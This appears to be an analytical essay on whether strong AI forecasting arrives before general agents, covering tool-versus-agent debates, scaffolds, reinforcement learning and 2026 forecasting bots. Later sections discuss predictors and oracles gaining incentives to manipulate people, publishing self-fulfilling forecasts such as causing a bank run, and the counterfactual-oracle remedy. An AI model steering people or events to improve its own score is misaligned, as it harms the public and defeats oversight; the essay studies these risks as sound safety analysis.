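But Nayebi also found that an agent can make every simple either-or bet perfectly without its choices revealing the probabilities. For example, the right bet is "no flood" whether the chance of a flood is 0.1 or 0.3. To tell these apart, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between a prize if there is a flood and a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. Suppose the observer offers this choice ten times, with the lottery's chance set at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that puts the chance of a flood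 at 0.3 will bet on the flood in the first three cases, so the observer estimates its probability as three out of ten, or 0.3. With ten such choices and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

This closely resembles Gneiting and Raftery's explanation of proper scoring rules as collections of decisions with different thresholds. An agent that makes the right decision at every threshold has, in effect, passed a forecasting test. A sufficiently general agent must therefore be able to predict, but this is partly because such a demanding standard of generality includes prediction.

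### How an agent can act well on bad forecasts

Ordinary competence requires much less. Suppose an agent in charge of the river town's flood gate believes the chance of a flood is 0.2 with the gate open and 0.5 with it closed, when the true chances are 0.1 and 0.3. At the original cost of 15 for opening, it calculates an expected cost of 35 if it opens the gate and 50 if it doesn't, so it correctly opens the gate. Its forecasts would still be noticeably worse than those of someone who knew the true chances, with an expected Brier score worse by 0.01 with the gate open and by 0.04 with it closed.

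The agent's mistake starts to matter when the cost of opening the gate changes, because the agent will open it at any cost below 30, although doing so is worthwhile only below 20. To choose correctly at every cost, the agent needs only the correct difference between the two chances. The hydrologist had that difference right, and so gave the right advice despite wrongly putting the chances at 0.5 and 0.7.

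A different kind of decision would expose that error. If the town could buy full flood insurance for 25 after opening the gate, an agent that believes the chance is 0.5 would buy it, even though the expected loss at the true chance of 0.1 is only 10. Each new kind of decision rules out more wrong beliefs, but an agent with a narrow job may face too few kinds of decision for its probabilities to become accurate.

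### From an agent's model to answers about the world

An agent may contain an accurate model without being able to report it, just as a cyclist can correct a wobble without being able to say how far the bicycle is leaning. The observer in Richens and colleagues' theorem therefore infers the model from the agent's choices, but this takes many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of starting state, action and result. With 50 tries per goal and an efficient search for the point where the agent's choice switches, each combination takes about six questions, or about 12,000 in total. Nobody could list the states of a national economy, let alone question an agent about every pair of them.

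The recovered numbers also describe single steps, while forecasting questions usually concern events many steps away. Answering them means running the model forward, and small errors can accumulate. For example, if a chain of ten events has a 0.9 chance of continuing at each step, it has a 0.35 chance of reaching the end, but an estimate of 0.95 per step would put that chance at 0.60.

One can ask an agent built on a language model for a probability, which is much easier than inferring one from its actions. But the theorem is about how the agent acts, so it doesn't guarantee that the probability the agent states will match the one its actions imply.

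A more basic problem is that the model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. Stockfish's choices could at most reveal a model of chess, which couldn't be used to forecast an election. A general agent can work in unfamiliar settings, but it may do so by finding things out as it goes along. A plumber who doesn't know which joint is leaking can tighten one and look, but a forecaster who has to give the odds of an election result can't try one out first.

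The theorem doesn't fully cover unfamiliar settings either, because it assumes that the environment stays the same. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that keep performing well when something disturbs their environment. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that to keep control of an outcome through such disturbances, an agent has to know what influences that outcome, what influences those influences, and so on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. This supports the near-subset claim, because agents that can cope with change must know more about how their world works. But the knowledge still concerns whatever affects the agent's own success, which may not include the result of a foreign election.

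### What "nearly" leaves out

A general agent could therefore lack at least three things that a good forecaster needs: calibration, breadth and the ability to answer in words.

Calibration is probably the easiest to add. Turtel and colleagues more than halved a language model's calibration error with training that took little work compared with building the model. But the model's earlier training had already covered a very wide range of subjects, so we can infer little from the result about how hard it would be to give an agent that breadth.

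The gap in breadth could be much larger. An agent that runs a warehouse well needs to predict deliveries, breakdowns, staff absences and perhaps strikes, but not a court ruling in another country. An agent that could run any kind of organisation anywhere would need to know far more, and the gap between it and a general forecaster would be small. How close the near-subset claim is to being true therefore depends on how demanding the definition of general agency is.

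Answering a forecasting question posed in words requires interpreting the question as well as producing a number. The answer to "Will the river flood before the end of April?" depends on which gauge counts, how high the water has to rise and what happens if the gauge breaks. An agent that follows written instructions probably has most of this interpretive skill already, but a robot that learned only from rewards may have none of it.

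### Why needing fewer parts does not mean arriving earlier

Suppose the missing parts really are small. If T_A is the date of the first general agent and *e* is the time it takes to add what is missing, then the date of the first strong forecaster, T_F, satisfies

$$T_F \le T_A + e$$

This allows forecasting to come slightly later than agency. Even if *e* is zero, both could arrive on the same day, in the same system. The near-subset claim therefore limits how late forecasting can arrive but gives no reason to expect it early, so it can't by itself establish that strong forecasting would give warning of capable agents.

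The inequality also holds only if the forecaster and the agent are at matching levels of skill. Everyone who finishes a triathlon can run, but many of them will never win a city marathon. Likewise, an agent may need only rough predictions to book travel, fix software or manage a warehouse, while a milestone for forecasting might require a system to beat the best human forecasters. Richens and colleagues' error bound implies the same, since it guarantees a more accurate model only as the agent succeeds more often or at longer goals. The arrival of general agents would therefore guarantee superhuman forecasting only if their goals were hard enough to require it.

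## How much must be added to a predictor to make an agent

The near-subset claim starts from a finished agent and asks how much forecasting ability comes with it. One can also start from a finished predictor and ask how much work separates it from an agent. If that work takes a time *g*, the date of the first general agent, T_A, is at most *g* later than the date of the first sufficiently strong predictor, T_P:

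$$T_A \le T_P + g$$

This assumes that somebody wants to do the work. If *g* is a few weeks, strong prediction is hardly a separate stage, because agents follow almost immediately. If *g* is ten years, prediction is a distinct milestone, and people could use predictors for a long time before they had to deal with agents.

### A tool that stops before acting

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that a highly intelligent system does not have to act. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which was part of a critique of a research group working on the dangers of advanced AI. His main example is Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide.

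Karnofsky calls such a program a *tool*. A tool and an agent both start by calculating, from the available data, which action would most increase some chosen quantity. The tool then explains the result, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. In the river town, a tool would display "open the gate: expected cost 25, against 30 if it stays closed", and an agent would do the same calculation and start the motor. As long as the calculation is a separate step in the code, a programmer can choose whether the program then explains the action or carries it out. Karnofsky thought that most software already worked this way and that general AI probably could too.

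Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, objected in a conversation and emails with Karnofsky that only a few lines of code would separate a tool from an agent (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Anyone could connect a question-answering system to a trivial "master" program that would keep asking which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then send them. Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be enormously dangerous, but worried more about what a human owner might do with it. He replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects it to one, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting.

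Engineers have found it very tempting to build a car that drives itself. This wasn't easy, because such a car has to recognise pedestrians, judge gaps and control the brakes, and a route planner does none of these things.

How much must be added to make an agent depends on what the tool already contains. Karnofsky sketched a tool as a program that loops over every possible action and follows the expected-utility rule, but reports the best action instead of taking it. Such a program already predicts outcomes, evaluates them and chooses an action, so only the execution is missing. A bare predictor needs much more, because something else has to suggest the actions and evaluate their outcomes.

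Checking "every possible action" would also take a lot of computation, since ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans. Yudkowsky pointed out in reply to Karnofsky that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a general planner would need some way to find good plans without examining all the others.

### The 2020 exchange

By 2020 the question had become more concrete, because predictors were improving along smooth curves. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models to predict images, video, combinations of images and text, and solutions to mathematical problems. In each case the average loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, fell as computing power *C* rose, following a formula of this kind:

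$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, and C_0 and α are constants fitted to the results. Extending the curve gives an estimate of when a model will reach a certain loss, but not of what else the model will be able to do by then.

gwern (2020), a pseudonymous researcher, shared the paper on the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October. In the comments Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, asked where human performance would lie on the new curves. Another commenter doubted that human-level text prediction would mean human-level ability in general. A future "GPT-6" that predicted text almost as well as a person might resemble an articulate amnesiac, with good short-term memory and a habit of making things up.

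The sceptic thought that bigger models might well reach a humanlike understanding of language. Models also seemed to be making some progress on cumulative learning, or building on what they had already learned, though this might need some help from reinforcement learning. But the sceptic saw no progress in their ability to discover new kinds of action or to manage their own thinking over a long plan, so two or maybe three breakthroughs were still needed. Until then, the sceptic expected an excellent text generator that would transform parts of the economy but couldn't plan.

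Kokotajlo agreed that text prediction might reach human level long before everything else, but thought the other abilities could also arrive at the same time. Developers might find it fairly easy to retrain the predictor as an agent, or to put it inside a larger system that searched through possible actions. Even if both attempts failed, the predictor might automate so many jobs that the profits would pay for inventing whatever was missing. It might also be very good at persuasion, which Kokotajlo discussed a few weeks later in *Persuasion Tools* (2020).

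They disagreed most clearly about search. The sceptic expected a simple tree search built on GPT-6 to combine humanlike language with incredibly stupid behaviour. Kokotajlo expected it to be a fairly good agent and gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A tree search considers possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. AlphaZero's neural network keeps the search manageable by identifying promising moves and by estimating the chance of winning from each position, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

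The sceptic replied that AlphaZero chooses from a small, fixed set of legal moves. An agent in the real world faces a continuous range of actions, may not know which actions are available, and will find that they change over time. If it acts by writing text, a goal that takes decades to reach could require planning through millions of messages. The sceptic thought that building a search to handle all this would be at least as hard as building the language model, but accepted that search and reinforcement learning might produce an agent in a more restricted setting, such as persuading people.

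AlphaZero is also a poor precedent because its network was trained using search, rather than finished first and combined with search afterward. The network learned from games that the search program played against itself, and a better network improved the search that produced the next games. AlphaZero was also given the rules, so it could compute exactly which position each move would lead to. It shows that prediction and search can work extremely well together, but not that adding search to a predictor of human writing will produce an agent.

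But the sceptic underestimated how much a language model can narrow the choice of actions. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^47 different ten-piece messages. If the task is to book a train ticket, a good model will give nearly all of its probability to a tiny fraction of them, so a search can ignore the rest.

### Four ways to make a predictor act

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent is to prompt it to predict what an agent would do. A developer writes the beginning of a document in which a skilled engineer is operating the flood gate, includes the latest river readings and lets the model continue. The prompt supplies a goal, and the model's predictions of the engineer's next words serve as actions.

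This method doesn't check whether the actions work. A faithful predictor also reproduces the whole range of human behaviour instead of choosing the best action. Suppose 70 per cent of engineers would open the gate, so the model opens it 70 per cent of the time. If the town's expected loss is 25 when the gate is opened and 30 when it isn't, the model averages a loss of 26.5, while always opening the gate would average 25. Imitation can also go wrong because records of other people's decisions lack some of the causal information that a decision maker needs, as Genewein and colleagues note.

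A program can instead generate many possible answers or plans and pick the one that scores best. This adds an evaluator, and the result depends heavily on how good it is. Suppose the model proposes the right step in a plan half the time. If the evaluator can judge only complete plans, the program has to keep generating whole plans until one gets every step right. If it can judge each step, the program needs only two tries per step on average.

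| Steps in the plan | Average steps generated, judging whole plans | Average steps generated, judging each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 10 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 20 |
| 20 | about 21 million | 40 |

AlphaZero can judge a game halfway through by estimating its chance of winning. Most real-world plans can't be judged so reliably before they are finished. Suppose half of the proposed steps in a plan are right, and an evaluator accepts all of those but also accepts one in ten of the wrong ones. Each accepted step then has about a 91 per cent chance of being right, and a 20-step plan has only about a 15 per cent chance of being entirely right. More computing power doesn't solve this. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress has come from better ways of narrowing the search.

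A scaffold is code that lets a model act and receive the results. It runs each command the model writes, such as opening a web page or editing a file, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next command. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, ran GPT-4 in such a loop. A scaffold also provides memory outside the model. The model can use feedback to correct its mistakes, but only if it can detect them, and the scaffold can't supply that ability. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from 2025, argued that language models were still terrible at staying on target during long tasks. Software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops.

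Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, a grader rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the successful sequences of words and actions more likely. In one common version, the developer also penalises the model for moving too far from the original predictor. The ideal result then gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

$$P(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

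where P(y) is the predictor's original probability, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^5, or about 148, and raises its probability to about 0.60. An answer that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

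Training an agent by rewarding success is much easier when it starts as a good predictor. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and only one of 100 options is correct at each step. A program that chose at random would succeed about once in 10^40 attempts, so in practice there would be no success to reward. A predictor that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 87 attempts, often enough to learn from.

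Reinforcement learning still needs a grader, and good graders are much easier to build for mathematics and programming than for running a company. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or using Excel for financial modelling. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job as people do. He has since shortened his forecasts considerably, but he identified a real gap between training a model in many separate skills and giving it the ability to pick up a new one unaided.

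### How much of the work prediction does

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared a language model trained to predict text to an "intelligence forklift". In his account, the model supplies most of the capability, and a light adapter turns it into something useful, such as a chatbot or an agent that trades stocks. The adapter consists of some further training on examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and a prompt. Barak estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computing power used to build such a system.

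Barak argued on practical grounds that intelligence comes mostly from prediction on fixed data, and that agency is a separate and much smaller addition. A large model needs trillions of pieces of text to learn from. Stored text can provide them immediately, whereas an agent has to act and then wait to see what happens. Barak didn't deny that people would build agents or that agents would be useful.

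However, the share of computing power an addition uses doesn't measure how much it contributes to the system's ability. Brakes are a small part of the cost of a car, but nobody could drive safely without them. An addition that takes little computing power may also take people a long time to invent.

The 99.9 per cent figure also dates from before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train its models o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Its charts show scores on a mathematics competition for school students rising from about 26 per cent to 88 per cent as the computing power for reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. If a developer started with Barak's proportions and increased the smaller part by that much, that part would use about ten times as much computing power as the original training.

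The improvement of 62 percentage points is very large, but we can't work out from the charts what share of the final ability came from reinforcement learning. That training began with a model that had already learned a great deal of mathematics from predicting text. Without this knowledge, the model would have produced almost no correct answers to reward. Because the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the earlier training, the final ability can't be neatly divided between the two stages.

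Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think Barak's division of labour could continue in much more capable systems. Recent work on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, suggests that the predictor could in principle do most of the difficult computation. For example, an agent could learn to predict its own later choices instead of working them out through a long search. It would still need something on top of the predictor to plan and decide. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how well current scaffolds plan and decide, and how far models learn to do so implicitly through reinforcement learning.

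They also discuss systems that would leave this part out. An *oracle* would answer questions, possibly at a superhuman level, without pursuing goals of its own. A *myopic* system would have goals but consider only a short period ahead, which should reduce its incentive to gather resources or avoid being switched off.

The boundary between these systems and agents isn't very sharp. Genewein and colleagues point out that an oracle that keeps interacting with people is already a kind of agent, whose only actions are its answers. If its goal is to make its future predictions as accurate as possible, it also has an incentive to make the world more predictable, for instance by steering people towards easier questions. That incentive comes from scoring the oracle on a world that its answers can change. Training on a fixed collection of text doesn't create it in the same way, because predictions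 can't change the text.

Even a clean separation between predictor and agent might not last. Karnofsky's tool needs a person to approve each action, which is slow and expensive. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be both more intelligent and more profitable than tools.

### Which side later systems support

Later systems support Kokotajlo on the main point. Developers turned text predictors into capable agents by retraining them and adding scaffolds, without replacing them with something fundamentally different. In one case that Genewein and colleagues cite, AI translated Bun, a software project with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This is very hard to reconcile with the claim in *A Bear Case* that software agents break down when programs become complex.

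The sceptic had singled out discovering new kinds of action as an area where language models were making no progress. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests a closely related ability by placing an agent in unfamiliar turn-based environments, where it has to explore, work out the goal and learn how everything works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. GPT-6 Astra represented the mechanics of each environment as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning actions. The model is far from a bare text predictor, which limits the comparison with the hypothetical GPT-6 of 2020. ARC Prize also describes a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so it could reuse earlier work.

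The sceptic was right that a simple wrapper would not be enough. Neither plain tree search over a language model's text nor prompting produced these agents. Asking a model to think step by step improved its answers, but long chains of reasoning in which the model corrects itself became reliable only with large-scale reinforcement learning. The sceptic's doubts about cumulative learning and long-term planning are also still partly justified. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, tasks involving very long texts and robust planning among the clear practical weaknesses of current models.

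Whether developers needed two or three breakthroughs depends on what counts as one. Tree search and reinforcement learning were both well known in 2020, so nobody had to discover a new principle. But the first widely used reasoning models came about four years after the exchange, and turning them into dependable agents took a great deal of money and engineering. For the text predictors of 2020, *g* was therefore several years, long enough for text prediction to count as a separate stage.

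The next gap between predictor and agent could be much shorter. Some of the earlier delay came from weak early predictors, and the rest from building scaffolds, practice environments and training methods that developers now have. A company that trained a much better text predictor today could start turning it into an agent immediately, so the predictor would give much less warning of agents than GPT-3 did.

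## Whether a strong predictor can do without acting

Two arguments suggest that any strong predictor has to act. The first is that a forecaster has to find things out, so it must choose what to read, what to test and what to think about next. The second is that publishing a forecast is an action when people respond to it, and their responses can affect the forecaster's own score.

### Why good predictions take work

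In a passage on "impure predictors" in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that finding things out involves steering. To predict some part of the physical world, a researcher may need a new theory and an experiment to test it. Halfway through building the apparatus, the researcher may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. Even deciding which thoughts to think, and in what order, takes strategy. Predictions are easier to grade than goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this doesn't mean that anyone can build a superintelligence that only predicts.

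Suppose a hydrologist puts the chance of a flood at 0.3 and has time to check one source before reporting. Checking an upstream gauge is equally likely to change the estimate to 0.05 or 0.55, while checking an old newspaper archive is equally likely to change it to 0.25 or 0.35.

| Source checked | Estimate afterwards | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.210 |
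| Archive | 0.25 or 0.35 | 0.208 |
| Gauge | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.148 |

A hydrologist should check the river gauge if it is the source most likely to improve the forecast. This choice follows the expected-utility rule, with sources as the possible actions and accuracy as the goal. A forecaster that chooses its own research therefore has all three parts of an agent (predictions, actions and a goal), even if it only aims for a better answer.

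gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* goes further and argues that agents will be better than tools at prediction itself. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool can, and it will do better wherever acting helps. (This assumes that it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.) The gain can be very large. Suppose the hydrologist wants to know, to the nearest centimetre, how high the water must rise before a river bank gives way, and the answer lies somewhere between 0 and 10 metres. With a laboratory model, the hydrologist can set the level and halve the remaining range with each test, which takes about 10 tests. Someone who can only watch a river rise to random levels would need on the order of a thousand observations.

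The essay also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions absent from the human games.

The comparison between agents and tools shows only that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, not that a tool must be weak. AlphaGo's improvement may not carry over to forecasting either, because AlphaGo got better at choosing moves in a game it could replay millions of times, and a forecaster can't replay an election. Gwern also counts many things as actions, including which parts of an input a network focuses on and how long it computes. If those choices make a system an agent, nearly every modern language model is one, even without tools. It is more useful to ask how far a system's choices reach beyond its own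 computation.

| What the system chooses | Example | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| What to compute | Estimating spring and autumn floods separately | None |
| What to read | Looking up the upstream gauge | Almost none |
| What to test | Running water through a laboratory model | Small, and a person can approve it first |
| What to change | Leaving the flood gate closed to see what happens | Possibly a flooded town |

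Only the last row involves the kind of action that makes people worry about agents, and most forecasting doesn't need it.

gwern's other argument is economic. People use Google Maps because they want to arrive somewhere, so they would usually prefer a car that takes them there to a list of directions. Human approval also limits the speed of the whole process. If it takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. In chess contests between teams of humans and programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

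This is a good reason to expect companies to build agents, but not to think that predictors forecast badly. It is also weaker for forecasting than for driving, because forecasts are often less urgent. For example, an insurer setting next year's flood premiums can wait an hour for an accurate probability.

### How forecasting systems gather evidence

The forecasting systems of 2026 offer a practical test of whether a strong predictor can do without acting, because their makers can use as much or as little agency as improves the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that such a system is usually an ordinary frontier model in a scaffold that guides it through a long research process.

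The post describes a run in which a system built by the company FutureSearch forecast whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, helper agents that each work on part of a problem. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7 per cent and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that the United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate.

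FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes each forecast as a full agent run, in which the agent does dozens of searches and reads dozens of pages. The company keeps the details of its production system private.

Cassi AI, whose system led the ForecastBench tournament in summer 2026, uses a more clearly staged process. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it works roughly as follows:

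1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves up-to-date material and filters it for relevance and recency.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that if a question is also on a prediction platform, Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price. If the two differ a lot, the system has a language model review the forecast. This improved the Brier score by almost 0.01. The market price reflects other people's forecasts, so the system's score on those questions doesn't measure only its own forecasting ability.

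One round of searching is often not enough. Thonks' *One Shot Is Not Enough* gives the example of a hobbyist's forecasting bot that was asked whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least 10 new cases between late February and 1 May 2026. The bot ran all its searches at the same time and learned that the court accepts about 65 to 75 cases over some 40 active weeks. It multiplied the weekly average by nine and a half weeks, expected 15 to 18 cases, and gave a probability of 76.4 per cent. But the court's rate of accepting cases varies widely over the year. Someone who found the court's own records and then checked them year by year would have said 10 to 15 per cent.

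The bot's maker replaced the single search with a loop in which the model lists the information it needs, takes a research step, reads the result and chooses the next step. The bot combines ten forecasts, and the share of questions on which they differed enough to need a supervising model fell from 21 per cent to 6 per cent after the change. The bot's typical score also rose, but the questions were different, and Thonks leaves open whether its forecasts improved. The closer agreement might even be a bad sign, if the research summary pushes all ten forecasts towards the same mistake.

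### How much the scaffold adds

*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament for bots, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares forecasters who answered the same questions. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals 6 to 12 months of progress, and nine is the middle of that range.

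The estimate is rough. Choosing the five best bots after the tournament also selects for luck, which makes scaffolding look more valuable than it is. But Astral Codex Ten points out that the estimate was about nine months old by July 2026, and several people in the field thought it too low.

The nine months also don't measure the value of acting, because scaffolds do several things that involve no research, such as combining forecasts and correcting overconfidence. Metaculus gave its plain bots current news and combined five forecasts from each, so it compared simple research with elaborate research, rather than research with none.

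Removing search entirely hurts accuracy much more. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater's AI laboratory, describes a system that searches repeatedly, uses a supervisor agent to reconcile conflicting forecasts, and then adjusts the probabilities statistically. In a live test on 64 market questions, removing search made its Brier score 3.6 times as bad, according to Metaculus. The full system scored 0.1002, which implies about 0.36 without search. Answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25. A model without recent news can do worse than that on fast-moving questions because it may be confident about a situation that no longer exists.

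Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* found that scaffolding mattered much more once nearly all entrants used frontier models. But the best scaffold differs from model to model. FutureSearch ran the same models, with the same prompts and questions, in its own scaffold and in scaffolds supplied by the models' developers. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in its developer's scaffold, on a scale like the Brier score, but cost about four times as much. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at a comparable level of effort. At maximum effort, it did slightly worse in its developer's scaffold, mainly on questions about events 60 days ahead.

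### Whether something else could do the gathering

A fixed program can gather evidence well when the same sources matter every time. A flood forecaster could read the same five gauges each morning without choosing where to look. A fixed program works less well for the Supreme Court question, because the right place to look next depended on what the last page contained. A programmer could have written a special rule for that court, but not for every question people might ask.

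A person could choose the searches instead, though this would be slower, as gwern describes. If somebody took 30 seconds to approve each of 40 searches, a five-minute forecast would take about 25 minutes. That delay would be a nuisance for a trader but not for a government planning flood defences, so human control over research is feasible wherever the answer isn't urgent.

A system can also assign research and forecasting to separate components. In Thonks' bot, a research agent collects up to 25,000 words of notes, a second model condenses them into a brief, and ten forecasters read only the brief. The forecasters don't have to act, but they depend on an agent to find the evidence, so a good score for the whole bot partly reflects research skill.

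FutureSearch's testing method shows that an agent can research a forecast with little effect on the world. Its benchmark has 1,907 questions whose answers are already known. For each question, the agent searches a frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages, and the server blocks anything from after the simulated forecast date. Nothing the agent does can alter the event, and FutureSearch found that rankings from these tests match those from live questions fairly well. Skilled forecasting may need an agent that decides what to read, but that agent can work from a frozen collection with no way to send anything out.

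Questions that nobody has investigated need experiments, because a library has no answers to them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a predictor can help design experiments without being an agent. In the hydrologist's case, a predictor could estimate how each source would change the forecast, a few lines of ordinary code could then pick the gauge, and a person would carry out the experiment. Something still has to think of the candidate experiments, which is often the hard part, but a person can inspect the proposals before any experiment is run.

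### Forecasts that change the event

Even a predictor that does no research can affect the world through its answers. A prediction that changes what it predicts is usually called *performative*, after *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues.

Suppose a well-known system publishes a forecast of the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 5 per cent. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw it, and the chance is 99 per cent.

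| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0700 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.0460 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent are both self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have reacted to it. But the 99 per cent forecast gets a much better score because it makes a run nearly certain. Even an inaccurate forecast of 80 per cent scores slightly better than the accurate forecast of 5 per cent.

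Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward honesty only when the chance of the event is fixed. Let *p* be the published forecast and *q* the chance of a run, which now depends on *p*. The expected Brier score is still q(1 − q) + (p − q)², but the forecaster can now reduce the first term, which used to be an unavoidable penalty, by making the event more predictable. If *q* changes smoothly with *p*, the slope of the expected score is

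$$2(p-q) + (1-2p)\frac{dq}{dp}$$

The first part corrects the forecast towards the truth, and the second rewards the forecaster for changing the outcome it is forecasting. Whether a predictor learns to manipulate people depends largely on whether its training includes the second part.

Suppose a developer trains the system only to match the record of what happened. If it starts by publishing a 30 per cent chance of a run, runs follow 5 per cent of the time, and training lowers the forecast to 5 per cent. If it starts at 60 per cent, runs follow 99 per cent of the time, and training raises the forecast to 99 per cent. The system settles on the consistent forecast that is on the same side of the threshold as its starting forecast, and the training does not favour the one that leads to a run.

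Suppose a company tests two versions in twenty towns each and keeps the one with the better score. The calm version publishes 5 per cent in every town, and about one town has a run. The alarming version publishes 99 per cent and causes runs in nearly all of its towns. The company keeps the alarming version, although neither version was trying to cause a run. By choosing the better score, the company brings the second part of the formula back in.

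Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Predictions of 5 and 99 per cent both meet this condition. They call a predictor *performatively optimal* if it has the best score after allowing for its effects, and only the 99 per cent prediction is optimal.

*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, originally argued that ordinary training would be enough to make a powerful predictor choose the most predictable future. In its example, Alice and Bob, two colleagues in an AI laboratory, suspect each other. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he reads the prediction and spreads rumours about her, and she then denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The essay claimed that the system would publish the prediction whose outcome was easier to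 predict.

The author has since withdrawn the argument. Suppose a model tells the first story 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, and people make whichever story it tells come true. The record will show the same percentages, so training the model to match the record won't change them, even if the second story is easier to predict. The author still expects the model's learning method to favour simpler stories, which could have strange results, but no longer expects the model to search for the most predictable future.

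When several forecasts would each come true if published, accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. Abram Demski makes this point in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a start-up building a machine to predict everything. An intern worries that the machine's answers will move share prices and votes. The inventor replies that the machine is only an impartial observer. The intern responds that if several predictions would each come true, the machine has to choose one somehow.

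In other cases no forecast is consistent. Suppose the river town opens its flood gate whenever the published chance of a flood is at least 0.2. Any forecast of 0.2 or more makes the town open the gate, which lowers the chance to 0.1. Any lower forecast leaves the gate closed and the chance at 0.3, so every forecast is wrong once the town has read it. The obvious solution is to publish two numbers, 0.3 if the gate stays closed and 0.1 if it opens.

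How much a forecast changes the outcome it predicts depends on the audience. One question in a 2026 tournament was how much norovirus would show up in American wastewater on 1 August, and it is hard to see how a bot's answer could have changed that. Forecasts of bank runs, elections and share prices could change the outcome, and these are also the subjects on which people would pay most attention to a famously accurate machine.

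### An answer that nobody reads

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a *counterfactual oracle*. Before the system answers, a random device determines whether anyone will see the answer, and occasionally nobody does. The system stores these unseen answers and grades them automatically after the event. It gets no grade for answers that people read.

The system is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads, so it scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. If the chance of a bank run without a published forecast is 5 per cent, it forecasts 5 per cent. Causing a panic would not improve its score, because it gets no score for a forecast that depositors see.

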